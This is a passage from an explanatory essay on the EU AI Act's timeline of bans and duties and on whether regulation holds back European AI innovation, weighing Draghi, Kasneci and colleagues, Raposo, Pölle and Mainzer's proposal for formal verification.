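| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material; postponed duty of providers to mark AI-generated content |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out systems under supervision |
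| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products such as medical devices and machinery |

The EU therefore added bans and postponed checks in the same regulation. The checks are the part closest to what Mainzer wants.

### Does regulation slow European innovation?

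Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report that excessive regulation, unclear enforcement and burdensome compliance drive AI talent and investment out of the EU. *Europe's AI Imperative* (Kasneci, Gasser and colleagues, 2025), a strategy paper from Mainzer's former university in Munich, takes the warning seriously. *Europas digitale Innovationskraft im regulatorischen Korsett*, from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to Germany's Christian Democrats, adds that the risk of high fines deters companies from trying new business models. Regulation probably burdens small companies most, because a ten-person start-up may need much the same legal advice as a corporation with a hundred lawyers.

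Regulation alone does not explain Europe's position. The figures from Kasneci and colleagues point at least as much to a lack of money and hardware. Annual venture capital investment in AI in the EU is about an eighth of the US level and about half of China's, and Europe makes less than 10 per cent of the world's semiconductors. The cost of complying with the AI Act's high-risk duties cannot have caused these gaps, because no company has had to comply yet. The prospect of strict rules may still have put investors off, and European data protection law has applied since 2018. But China has also regulated recommendation algorithms and generative AI, and Kasneci and colleagues still see it narrowing the gap with the United States.

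Vague rules can hurt a company as much as strict ones. The maker of the ranking software cannot budget for an oversight test that nobody has written. The Bertelsmann study therefore uses "simplification" to mean more precise regulation with clear responsibilities, not deregulation. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also objects to the substance of the rules. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and the 2026 changes more cosmetic than real, since they only delay the requirements. The delay helps if the standards bodies use it to finish their work; otherwise, companies will face the same uncertainty in December 2027.

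Mainzer answers the charge by arguing that ethics can be an incentive. Kasneci and colleagues similarly propose a voluntary "AI Trust Certificate" from outside examiners. They also propose lightly supervised sandboxes and a review of definitions and risk levels every 18 months in fast-moving areas. Such incentives work best where the buyer and the person at risk want the same thing. A hospital might well pay more for certified software, because it would itself suffer from the errors. An employer has less reason to pay more for fair ranking software, since the rejected applicants bear most of the harm and do not choose the product.

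In other cases ethics has to be a brake. The December 2026 ban, for example, is meant to stop companies from selling software that undresses people in photographs. In *The Regulation of AI*, Pölle (2026) accepts that protecting human rights and promoting innovation are in many respects mutually exclusive if authorities enforce the rules effectively, but still finds the European approach promising in the long term. Pölle defends regulation more candidly than Mainzer does, because Pölle admits that it can hold back innovation.

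Mainzer's own proposal would also be expensive. He concedes in the talk that practitioners may find combining causal learning with formally certified programs laborious and ambitious. The AI Act lets makers of high-risk systems rely on testing, but he wants proof for those that are safety-critical. If the AI Act already strains a ten-person company, a duty to prove its software correct would strain it more. Public money for shared verification tools could lower the cost, but Mainzer does not say in the talk who should pay.
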